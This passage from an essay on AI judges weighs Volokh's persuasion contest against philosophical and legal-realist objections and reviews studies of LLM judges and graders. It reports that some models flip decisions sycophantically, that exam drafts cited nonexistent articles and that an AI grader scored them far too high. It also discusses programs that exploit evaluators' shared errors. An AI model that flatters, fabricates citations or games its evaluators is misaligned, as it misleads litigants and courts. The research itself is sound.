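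Kerr and Mathen's argument draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On their reading, people learn to follow a rule by growing up among others who use it, correct each other and treat breaches as wrong. They must also give the rule normative weight, which means taking it as a standard for what they ought to do. Someone who bets on court cases might correctly predict that the landlord will lose for lack of proof, but this person is only forecasting what people who follow the rule about proof will do, not following it. Kerr and Mathen suspect that an AI judge would be in a similar position, because it has had no childhood and no life in the community. They also doubt an AI judge's oath of office, because a robot programmed to believe it is human cannot have the moral intent that gives an oath its meaning.

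Volokh replies with two imaginary machines. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law, with instructions for applying them and resolving conflicts between them. Judge Robby might instead generate millions of possible opinions and screen them with an algorithm that compares each one to the binding precedents. Suppose Robby's opinions persuade the evaluators more often than Hal's or the average human judge's. Since the evaluators expect opinions to be consistent with the rules, this would mean they found Robby's more consistent. Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal just because it "follows rules" internally. If Hal wins instead, it wins because its opinions are better. He likewise treats the oath as a means to fair and impartial results, which a court could also secure by testing.

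The reply works well against the claim that a machine without a human upbringing must judge badly. But a program's method can still be evidence of how it will behave in new situations. Suppose the legislature passes a new deposit statute a month after the contest. Hal's programmers can add the new rule, while Robby still compares opinions with precedents that the statute has made obsolete. If every test case was older than the statute, both machines could have passed with the same score. Volokh could accept this and add cases about new statutes to the test. He would still be judging by output, but the organizers would need to know something about Robby's method to choose those cases.

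### The "syntax" argument

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) also opposes AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, but is unconvinced by Kerr and Mathen's appeal to community, since colonial judges could judge communities they did not belong to. The article offers a different argument, meant to hold even if an AI judge writes exactly what a good human judge would have.

The argument begins with two imaginary creatures, each in its own deterministic universe. A Martian knows the position of every particle and can predict a human judge's opinion word for word. A "syntax monster" makes equally perfect predictions from statistical patterns in existing texts. People then give these creatures the judges' jobs, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian could only explain that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge would have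 made the same order. The monster could only cite patterns of letters in other documents. Neither explanation is an argument that Tom ought to pay.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges have the same defect because they too work by correlation. More data would make their predictions more accurate without giving their decisions a basis in reasons. This would not matter if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no normative basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that a ruling does need one, and that Volokh's persuasive opinion cannot supply it afterwards. An onlooker could also write a justification for a bare verdict, and having the program write it makes no difference. Many cases also have several defensible outcomes, and one of them is right partly because it came from a process people had good grounds to choose in advance. A process that decides by reasons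 is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations.

In the deposit case, for example, a panel that read only the opinions could not tell the coin-tossing judge from the careful one. Volokh's contest might expose the coin-tossing over many cases, but it could not show what was wrong with this ruling.

The argument is less convincing when it moves from the monster to actual AI. The thought experiment stipulates that the monster does nothing but match patterns. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that when an AI "decides" a case, it predicts which outcome humans will regard as correct. That may describe the goal of much of a model's training, but it leaves open what the trained model computes when it reads a file. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that human reasoning arises from brain processes that are not normative in themselves, but denies that anything similar could happen in a computer, on the ground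 that algorithms, unlike thoughts, reduce to the electronic processes in their circuits. This claim is contestable, and perfect prediction in an imaginary universe does not establish it.

Juries are another difficulty because they decide some of the most serious cases without giving reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. One possible answer is that each juror has reasons, even if they stay secret. Another is that juries decide questions of fact, and correlations are a suitable basis for deciding those. Ebrahimi Afrouzi recognizes that the second answer would also make an AI juror's vote acceptable, and thinks that may not be a terrible outcome.

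## Whether a persuasive opinion is a correct one

An evaluator in Volokh's contest votes for an opinion if it persuades them that its result is legally correct, but they could be wrong. Suppose a program rules for the landlord in the deposit case, citing a statute that requires tenants to prove where a stain came from, and an expert evaluator finds the argument convincing and votes for it. If no such statute exists, the opinion may have given the money to the wrong person.

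### Why Volokh prefers persuasion

Volokh can accept that experts are sometimes persuaded of something false. He objects to scoring opinions for correctness because someone would first have to decide the right result in each case, and that person would be one more expert whom some argument had persuaded. Many legal questions, such as what sentence fits a crime, also call for discretion. Evaluators who only have to say whether an opinion persuaded them can apply whatever idea of correctness suits the question. Courts already work this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins even when nobody can prove that its answer is right.

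Persuasion can be manipulative, and Volokh quotes Cicero's warning that eloquence without wisdom usually does harm. He relies on the panel of retired judges to guard against this. They have spent decades listening to lawyers trying to persuade them, so he expects them to recognise arguments that make legal sense and ignore improper appeals to emotion. If they accept an opinion over the alternatives, he doesn't see what more anyone could reasonably ask of its author.

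Another yardstick is the average sentence that human judges would give. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences chosen by GPT, Gemini and Claude with the average from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. It found that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. An average makes sense for prison terms, but it includes any mistake that most judges share, and it is less useful when one side must win.

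*Judge AI* found that the language model followed the law more accurately than the human judges did. But the model's formalism closely matched that of a group of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to judge. The researchers concluded that the prospects for AI judges may depend less on technical progress than on old questions about what judging is.

Another option is to grade opinions with a marking scheme. A speaker in Stanford Law School's podcast *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* describes grading legal work by checking whether it mentions particular points, but also says that academics disagree about what a good contract is. Whoever writes the scheme has to settle such disagreements in advance.

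Volokh is right that no neutral measure of correctness covers every case, but parts of correctness are undisputed. Any statute an opinion cites must exist, and any quotation from a lease must be accurate. A court could check these things separately and reject a program that often got them wrong, however persuasive its opinions were.

### The opinion that nobody reads

An evaluator who reads only the opinion for the tenant learns the landlord's side only as that opinion presents it. Given the scores in the earlier example, at least 41% of evaluators would have agreed with whichever opinion they were given. These evaluators' votes are poor evidence that the tenant should win, because they would have voted for the landlord if they had read the other opinion.

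Volokh's design partly answers this objection. The human contestants write opinions in the same cases as the program, so if one of them rules for the landlord, the panel reads that side too. A judge who uses the program for drafting can also ask it for an opinion supporting each result. But the human contestants are average judges, and their opinions for the landlord may be weaker than the one the program wrote and discarded. Once the program decides cases alone, the parties see only the winning opinion.

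The court could publish both. Re imagines a rule under which an AI tool that has passed some neutral check writes a dissent to every judicial opinion, whether or not any judge wants one. Judges who received the dissent before deciding would have to think about it. Readers who saw it afterwards could tell more easily whether the judge had slanted the facts. Re thinks the practice would be most valuable where one judge sits alone, as in the deposit case, because no colleague can dissent.

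Evaluators could then vote on the two opinions together. In the deposit case, scores of 72% and 69% might become a split of 52 to 48, which better shows how close the case is. Re warns that readers may be persuaded by whichever opinion they read first, or last. The organizers could give half the panel the tenant's opinion first and the other half the landlord's. This would balance the effect across the panel, although individual votes would be no more reliable.

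### Selecting for evaluators' mistakes

Even evaluators who read both opinions may be swayed by things irrelevant to the law, such as a confident tone. A program that picks the most persuasive opinion will tend to pick opinions with these features.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each possible result has a merit score, which measures how well the law and the facts support it. The best opinion for that result has a persuasion score equal to the merit score plus a random error. Suppose also that in the deposit case, the merit score is 0.60 for the tenant's side and 0.55 for the landlord's. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10.

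The landlord wins if the error in the landlord's score exceeds the error in the tenant's by more than 0.05. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.141, so

*P*(landlord wins) = Φ(−0.05 / 0.141) ≈ 0.36

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The weaker result wins about 36% of the time.

The winning score is also too high on average. Over many such cases, the winning opinion scores about 0.635, while the result it supports has an average merit of 0.582, because an error that raises an opinion's score also makes it more likely to win. The effect grows if the program writes many drafts for each result and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is an obvious way to find the "most persuasive opinion" in Volokh's formula. If 100 drafts have the same merit and independent errors, the highest-scoring draft will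 score about 0.25 above its merit.

A bigger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose a single reader's error is 0.10 and the court averages the scores of ten readers. If their errors are independent, the weaker result wins 13% of the time, compared with 36% for a single reader. If half of the variance comes from errors that all ten share, it still wins 32% of the time. Retired judges with similar training probably do share some errors, and a developer who trains a program to persuade them may also train it to exploit those errors.

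Volokh could reply that the merits in this example are nearly equal, so either result is tolerable. If the merits were 0.90 and 0.30, the weaker result would almost never win. Human judges also make mistakes in close cases, and his test only requires the program to do as well as they do.

That is a good reply if the errors are random, but they may favour one kind of party. If evaluators overrate every opinion for a landlord by 0.10, the landlord in this example wins 64% of the time, and tenants with slightly better cases usually lose. The contest would not expose the bias, because the biased evaluators also award the points. Human judges may well have the same bias, but a human judge writes only one opinion, whereas the program searches for the one that scores best.

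### How far AI judges follow the better advocate

Suttle and Lillis measured how much a decision depends on the skill of the person arguing. Their judges were language models, so the results don't show how a panel of retired judges would react. But the results are relevant to Volokh's formula, because it uses a program to read each opinion and estimate how persuasive it is.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a combined total of 1,200. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and had to name the winner. Suttle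 and Lillis tested 20 judges, counting a model tested at two reasoning levels as two judges, and ran about 24,000 trials.

Because they assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won half its trials if only the facts and the law mattered. They defined a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, *p* is 0.25. A judge that the choice of advocate never affects has a *p* of about zero, and one that always sides with the same advocate has a *p* of 0.5.

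Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The table converts the results into percentages, with a separate column for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, or its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last two rows).

| Measure | All 20 judges | Large commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger advocate wins, average over all pairs | 58–70% | 60–63% |
| Strongest advocate beats the weakest | 63–91% | 66–79% |
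| Winner changes when the two sides swap places in the prompt | 11–58% | 11–18% |
| Judge abandons its first view after reading only an argument against it | 7–93% | 7–19% |

Some persuadability is desirable, since a judge ought to respond to a better argument. In the paper, Suttle and Lillis say that how much is too much is a political question. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, however, they described the size of the effect as undesirable and pointed out that it favours people who can afford the best advocates.

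A low persuadability score does not guarantee good judgment either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its answer in 58% of trials when the sides swapped places. It seems to have been less swayed by the better advocate mainly because it could not distinguish the better argument from the worse one.

The swaps also support Re's worry about reading order, at least for models. Of the 20 judges, three had a statistically significant preference for the side presented first and five for the side presented second. Others had no consistent preference but still changed many of their answers. For almost all the judges, these changes were much more common than the variation Suttle and Lillis saw when they repeated a case without any arguments.

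In the one-sided trials, a model acting as judge first decided a case without arguments and then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models usually kept their first decision, while many smaller ones changed it. The Claude models behaved differently when the prompt also contained their own earlier answer. With that answer included, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to go along with the user, and think that reading arguments for both sides largely removes it. This is another reason for any model that scores opinions to read the opinions on both sides.

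It is harder to say how much of the persuasion came from sound legal points. Suttle and Lillis had the same advocate argue against itself, with one version given the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That version won more often in all eight pairings, but usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. But all four Qwen judges also tended to favour the side that made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro judges favoured the side that made fewer. These opposite preferences look more like the errors in the calculation above than like sensitivity to merit.

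Finally, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, which is little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. A program that learned what persuades other models might therefore predict poorly what persuades people.

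Two graduates are a small sample, and retired judges might agree more. Suttle and Lillis did not assess whether the models' decisions were right. They also did not give the same arguments to human judges, who may be just as easy to sway.

### A Polish exam with two kinds of grader

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on this exam. They ran the test after the human candidates had taken the exam, with the same time limits. The researchers did not know the questions in advance and submitted the output uncorrected. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a collection of rulings and legal commentary.

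In the written part, candidates draft a judgment for a given set of facts. The pass mark is 50 out of 100, but a judgment with a fundamental error fails whatever its score. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade them, using criteria from the official documents and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee's score | GPT-4o's score |
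|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o largely agreed in grading the language of the two better judgments but disagreed about the law. For the use of legal provisions, worth up to 30 points, the committee gave all three models zero and GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant rulings and invented a problem that the case did not contain. Claude reached a largely correct result and might have passed a test of results alone, but its reasoning was inconsistent and it cited articles that do not exist.

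According to Karp and colleagues, even the committee at first thought the judgments were legally sound, and found the faults on closer reading. This supports Volokh's confidence in experienced evaluators, provided that they have time. In a contest with ten cases, ten human judges and one program, each evaluator would have to read 110 opinions and would be tempted to skim. The study also suggests that a program can badly misjudge an opinion's quality, even when it has the correct analysis to compare with.

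These were 2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could write now. The study also cannot show whether the models were more or less persuasive than the people who sat the same exam, because the committee does not seem to have graded blind and Karp and colleagues give no human candidates' scores.

### Blind comparisons so far

No published experiment appears to have run Volokh's contest with complete judicial opinions. The law professors' blind comparison of tutoring answers is still the closest in method. The two experiments that used human judges as a benchmark compared decisions or sentences, so they do not show whose reasons an expert would find more convincing.

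US federal judge Xavier Rodriguez has tested AI on something closer to everyday court work. After a long trial over Texas voting laws, his clerks and interns spent weeks summarising key testimony for the court's findings. An AI tool then repeated the task so that Rodriguez could compare its speed and quality with theirs, according to beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*, which relays a Bloomberg Law report. Rodriguez discusses the experience in *Judging AI* (2025). A summary of testimony is an important part of an opinion, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that one side should win.

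Even a perfect run of Volokh's contest would only measure persuasion. To test whether persuaded experts are right, researchers would need cases with a settled answer, such as those a clear statute decides. They could have a model write the best opinion it can for the right result and another for the wrong result, show each evaluator one of the two, and count how often the opinion for the wrong result persuades. If retired judges almost always rejected that opinion, Volokh's premise would be much better supported, at least for cases of that kind.

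### When persuasion becomes cheap

Re raises a different problem, which would arise even if today's experts were excellent judges of legal argument. Good legal writing has always been scarce, because it takes years to train a lawyer and many hours to write a strong brief. A well-argued opinion has therefore been some evidence that someone found real support for the result. If anyone can use AI to get an equally good opinion for either side within a minute, the quality of the writing is no longer evidence of that support.

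Re predicts that readers may then stop reading opinions and instead judge a ruling by who made it, which interest groups applaud it and what consequences trusted commentators expect. Courts would start to look like legislatures. Strong AI writing could also make easy cases seem hard by supplying clever arguments for a side that would once have had none. In the deposit case, the losing tenant could paste the ruling into a chatbot, ask for a ruling with the opposite result and find it just as convincing. The tenant might reasonably conclude that the court could have justified either result and chose to favor the landlord.

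The most hopeful reply also comes from Re. If both sides always have the best possible arguments, differences in money and talent matter less, and the stronger case may become easier to recognise. Automated dissents would help readers see whether a ruling is clearly right or a close call. Readers could also use AI to check an opinion's citations and look for gaps, which few of them have the resources to do now. Re points out that this outcome depends on the best arguments revealing what the law is, but they might instead leave opposing groups of readers equally confident. Each group might even get opinions written to suit its prejudices.

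Courts could also try to restore scarcity. Re suggests that judges may give up AI writing tools, and perhaps return to ruling aloud from the bench right after argument, to keep the authority that comes from writing their own reasons. People still admire chess grandmasters even though computers can beat them. But giving up AI would suit a supreme court better than a court with thousands of deposit disputes, where the savings are the main reason to use it.

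Re offers this as speculation, and nobody has yet measured whether people trust opinions less as AI writing spreads. Lawyers and law students rate documents lower when they are labelled as AI-written, which fits the prediction but shows only distrust of the label. Volokh's contest would not detect a general loss of trust, because it compares the program with human judges. If evaluators became so wary that the program persuaded them 20% of the time and the judges persuaded them 19% of the time, the program would still pass.

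## The legal realist charge that human opinions are rationalizations too

About a century ago, the American legal realists, who doubted that rules alone decide cases, held that judicial opinions may hide what really settled a case. Many objections to AI-written opinions assume instead that a human judge's opinion shows how the judge reached the decision. In *The invisible co-judge*, Mixon (2025), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, writes that judicial opinions "have always revealed the path to a conclusion" and contrasts them with the output of ChatGPT, which even its developers cannot fully explain. If the realists were right, a litigant who wants a human judge in order to get honest reasons may not get them.

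### Hutcheson, Frank and Llewellyn

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, described how he decided difficult cases. He studied the material, thought it over and waited for a hunch, a flash of intuition about which side should win. He worked out the chain of reasoning afterwards, to justify the hunch to himself and get it past his critics. He thought that good judges work this way.

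Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, took up the idea in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that people usually start with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it, and that judges do the same. The hunch could come from a personal dislike of beards or of a certain way of speaking, and it could affect which witnesses the judge believed. In the deposit case, the landlord might remind the judge of someone who once cheated him. The judge then finds the tenant more believable and writes that the tenant was a credible witness. An appeal court that has only the written record has little basis for questioning that finding.

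Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, was more interested in the rules. In *Some Realism About Realism* (1931), he claimed that in any case doubtful enough to be worth litigating, the judge can choose between at least two respectable legal premises that lead to opposite results. The two readings of "wear" in the lease are an example. A judge can deduce a result from either premise, but the deduction cannot explain why the judge picked that premise.

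Kancelaria Skarbiec's *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay from a Polish law firm, connects the realists' idea with later research in psychology. As a judge begins to lean towards one result, the evidence for it seems increasingly strong and the evidence against it increasingly weak, until the result feels inevitable even in a close case. Judges generally don't notice this shift, so they can sincerely describe their decisions as logical.

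### A strong claim and a moderate one

People sometimes credit the realists with the claim that reasons never constrain judges, because a judge can write an acceptable opinion for any result. A more moderate claim is that the law leaves more than one result open in hard cases, so something other than the law has to decide them.

The three realists mostly held the moderate view. Frank wrote that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and look for another, unless the judge is arbitrary or mad. Llewellyn limited his claim to doubtful cases, and in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he argued that the decisions of appeal courts are fairly predictable. Even Hutcheson studied the file before he waited for his hunch.

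The strong claim is also hard to reconcile with the disputes that never reach a judge. If a tenant has admitted burning the carpet with an iron, a lawyer will usually advise against suing. That advice would be worthless if judges could justify anything. Because clear cases tend to end early, published opinions make the law look less settled than it is.

The moderate claim is much more plausible, but it doesn't identify what settles the hard cases. It might be a defensible view about fairness between landlords and tenants, or dislike of this landlord. Holste and Spamann (2025) warn in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that showing irrelevant facts influence judges does not show that the law has little influence. Much of judges' behaviour remains unexplained, and either the law or irrelevant facts could account for it. To test the law's influence, an experiment needs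 to vary the law as well.

### A war crimes appeal before US federal judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) varied both in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with small changes to the file. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue.

The experiment varied two features of the case file independently, producing four versions, and each judge saw one. The first feature was a deliberately weak precedent, which supported the conviction in some files and counted against it in others. The second was the defendant. According to a summary in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017), the two fictitious defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which mattered legally.

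The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors surveyed by the researchers had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Taken at face value, this gap means that at least 45% of the judges would have voted differently if they had received the other defendant. Nobody can tell which judges those were, because each judge decided only one version. Two judges may have upheld the conviction and cited the precedent in almost identical opinions, even though the precedent was the true reason for only one of them.

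The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, because it had only about 16 judges on each side of the comparison, which gives a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points either way. A stronger precedent might also have influenced more judges.

Later experiments support the weak influence of legal materials better than the strong influence of sympathy. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports a larger version of the earlier experiment, with 299 judges from seven countries, in which precedent had a barely detectable effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. Their experiment does not establish what the judges were responding to.

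An experiment in China found the opposite mismatch between reasons and decisions. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Yet *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes but rarely mentioned those cases in their reasons, whereas the American judges wrote about a precedent that had no visible effect on them. In both countries, the written reasons matched what an opinion is supposed to contain better than they matched what influenced the judges.

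### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. *Judge AI* reports that the model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent but not on sympathy for the defendant. The judges had shown the reverse pattern. The model resembled the 91 students from elite US law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), who also followed the law regardless of sympathy for the defendant.

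*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, by Posner and Saran, describes how the researchers then tried to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post, which the chatbot Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, suggests that experienced judges depart from strict rules because good judging requires it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that their opinions are rationalizations. If a defendant's character is a proper reason to reverse a conviction, the judges could have said so in their opinions, but none did.

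GPT-4o is now several generations behind the current models. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran switched to GPT-5 and to Klerman and Spamann's car accident case. The judge in that case sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim, applying either a fixed rule or a more flexible standard, depending on the version. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard. Human judges departed from the law in some cases, somewhat more often under the standard, though that difference was not statistically significant.

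The second study therefore extends the first to newer models, another field of law, and flexible standards as well as rules. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that some of these departures may have been legitimate choices, because a standard gives judges discretion. The original experiment was also public before GPT-5 appeared, so it may have been in the model's training data.

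University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner offered an explanation for this formalism. Models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives behind it. If the realists are right that much of this reasoning is rationalization, a model trained on it may have learned to decide cases on grounds that judges only claim to use. On the two factors in the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o fit the official account better than the judges did. Posner still doubts that a model's stated reasons are what motivate its decisions, and an experiment that varies two facts cannot settle that.

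### The parity argument

The realist charge supports an argument for treating human and machine reasons alike:

1. The reasons in human judges' opinions are often not what caused their rulings.
2. People accept these rulings anyway, as long as the reasons justify them.
3. A mismatch that people accept in a human judge is no ground for rejecting a machine, unless the two differ in a relevant way.

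If all three are true, anyone who rejects an AI's ruling because its stated reasons may not be the real ones has to identify a relevant difference between AI and human judges.

Volokh makes this argument when discussing sincerity, to explain why he does not ask his AI judge how it reached its result. The true account might be that the program applied a series of mathematical operations to numbers derived from the case file, which would mean nothing to the parties. He sees human judges as similar, since people often cannot tell with confidence why they believed a witness or how they settled on a sentence. The neural networks in their brains produce a reaction, and they then offer explanations they hope will persuade.

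Volokh accepts that some insincerity is wrong. Everyone would condemn a judge who admitted choosing a result to please voters before an election. But he thinks an AI judge has no "real views" to betray and no career to advance, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere. He adds that an insincere human judge is hard to catch, because they can decline to discuss their past decisions, as most judges do.

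The first premise is well supported if "often" means a substantial share of hard cases, since the evidence comes from cases that researchers chose or built to be open to argument. The second is more doubtful. People accept an opinion because they assume it is honest, or because they cannot check. Volokh's judge who wants to please the voters could write a flawless opinion, and admitting that motive would still cause a scandal. People seem to tolerate the risk of a hidden motive much more readily than a motive they know about.

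### Results that "won't write"

Critics of the parity argument can point out that human judges sometimes fail to rationalize their hunches. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when its argument fails on paper. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual for judges to change their reasoning, or even the result, halfway through for this reason. If so, the reasons in the final opinion had some influence on the ruling, even though the hunch came first. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment could not have detected this because, as Liu observes, the judges wrote their reasons after giving their verdicts and could not go back.

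Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether judges decide differently when they write their reasons first. An earlier version, in Liu's thesis, describes experiments with 145 judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang. They read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. To get her wallet back, she chased their motorcycle and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter. For some of them, the file added that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. Some judges decided at once, some wrote their reasons first, and others had to wait one minute before deciding.

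| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who decided at once punished the corrupt official much more harshly for an unrelated act, but writing reasons first removed about three-quarters of the gap. In a separate case, some judges saw a defendant's earlier offences, which the law required them to consider, and writing did not weaken the effect of that information. This suggests that writing specifically reduced the influence of irrelevant facts. The judges may have underestimated the problem, since only one answered "often" when Liu asked how often feelings about litigants influenced their decisions.

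These results support the critics, but not very strongly. The groups were small, and the reduction in the sentencing gap was only marginally significant in the thesis. The one-minute wait worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may come from slowing down. A defender of parity can also reply that a program can write before it decides. Volokh's version drafts an opinion for every possible result and discards the less persuasive ones. For that program, a result "won't write" if its best opinion scores badly. In an easy case, this test works much like a judge's struggle with a draft. In a close case like the stained carpet, the program can write a good opinion for either side, though a skilled human may be able to as well.

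The reply is weaker when a human judge leaves the writing to a machine. In the published article, Liu also tested having someone else write the reasons, as law clerks often do, and found that this reinforced the judges' biases. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a similar process at a court in Shenzhen, where the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Nobody has shown that a model has the same effect as a human assistant, but the judge in Shenzhen makes the initial decision before seeing whether a written opinion can justify it. The judge is unlikely to discover that it can't by using a model that can argue for almost any result in a hard case.

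### Colleagues and later cases

Human judges also write for readers who can challenge their reasoning. On a panel, an opinion needs the votes of other judges. Volokh himself quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who described her move from arguing before the US Supreme Court to sitting on it as a shift "from persuading nine to persuading eight". A trial judge who expects an appeal must write an opinion that the higher court will uphold. Later cases also constrain what judges write because, as Schauer argued, giving a reason commits them beyond the present dispute.

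Such pressures could keep a judge's reasons and decisions fairly consistent with each other over a career, even if each case begins with a hunch. They were largely missing from the experiments, where the judges worked alone and faced no real appeal or later case. Posner makes the related point in his lecture that courts belong to a complex hierarchy and respond to one another and to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce around a machine.

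Defenders of parity can answer that these controls apply to the text of an opinion, whoever wrote it. An appeal court can reverse a program's ruling, and the next tenant's lawyer can quote it. Human judges don't always face much resistance either. The judge in the deposit case sits alone, and an appeal would probably cost more than the 1,200 dollars in dispute. In Pennsylvania, a court rule requires trial judges to write an opinion only after someone appeals. Volokh found that many of these opinions end by concluding that the judge's own order "should be affirmed". Such an opinion defends a decision already made, and readers can't tell from it whether the judge had those reasons before deciding.

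In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges, who could then use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Writing for lawyers who expect legal reasons may therefore make judges better at hiding a bias without removing it.

Still, a human judge can anticipate criticism and change the decision before anyone else reads it. A judge who is reversed may also remember it and rule differently next time. A program will take account of a reversal only if the court adds it to the prompt or the developer retrains the model. Unless one of these happens, a court cannot claim that its program is equal to a human judge in this respect.

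### Repairing both

If humans and machines share the same defect, that may be a reason to repair both. The realists' discovery did not make bias acceptable. Liu's experiments suggest that some repairs are easy. A court could require judges to write down their reasons before they vote, or at least to wait before voting. Liu also suggests that jurors might write private reasons before reaching a verdict. On this view, it would be odd to build a known weakness of human judges into a new system that designers can still change.

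Defenders of parity answer that courts cannot wait for perfect judges of either kind. If a court rejects the program, the tenant gets a human judge with the old defect, probably after a longer delay. *AI v. Judicial transparency* (Moskovitz, 2025), a reply to Mixon, cites evidence that some human judges apply legal principles inconsistently, especially when the defendant is a "bad guy", and suggests that AI may sometimes be more impartial.

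A program may also be easier to repair. Volokh proposes giving it the same case repeatedly, changing only a witness's race, sex or other irrelevant characteristics, and erasing its memory of each version before the next. Nobody can reliably test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the first version. A court could run the deposit file 100 times with a polite landlord and 100 times with a rude one. By comparing the results, it could detect a bias against rude landlords without trusting the program's written reasons.

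This is a good answer, but it no longer depends on parity between the program and judges. It now depends on people being able to examine the program's behaviour more closely than a judge's, and a court that skipped the tests would lose that advantage. The tests also find only the biases that someone thinks to look for, and Volokh concedes that some may be too subtle to notice. Judges have different dislikes, so a landlord who loses unfairly before one may do well before another. If every court in a state uses the same program, a bias that the tests miss will affect every landlord of that kind.

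## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

Comparing a program's rulings for polite and rude landlords can expose a bias, but it doesn't show whether the written reasons mention that bias. So when a change in the file changes the result, researchers who study the faithfulness of a model's reasons also check whether those reasons mention the change.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

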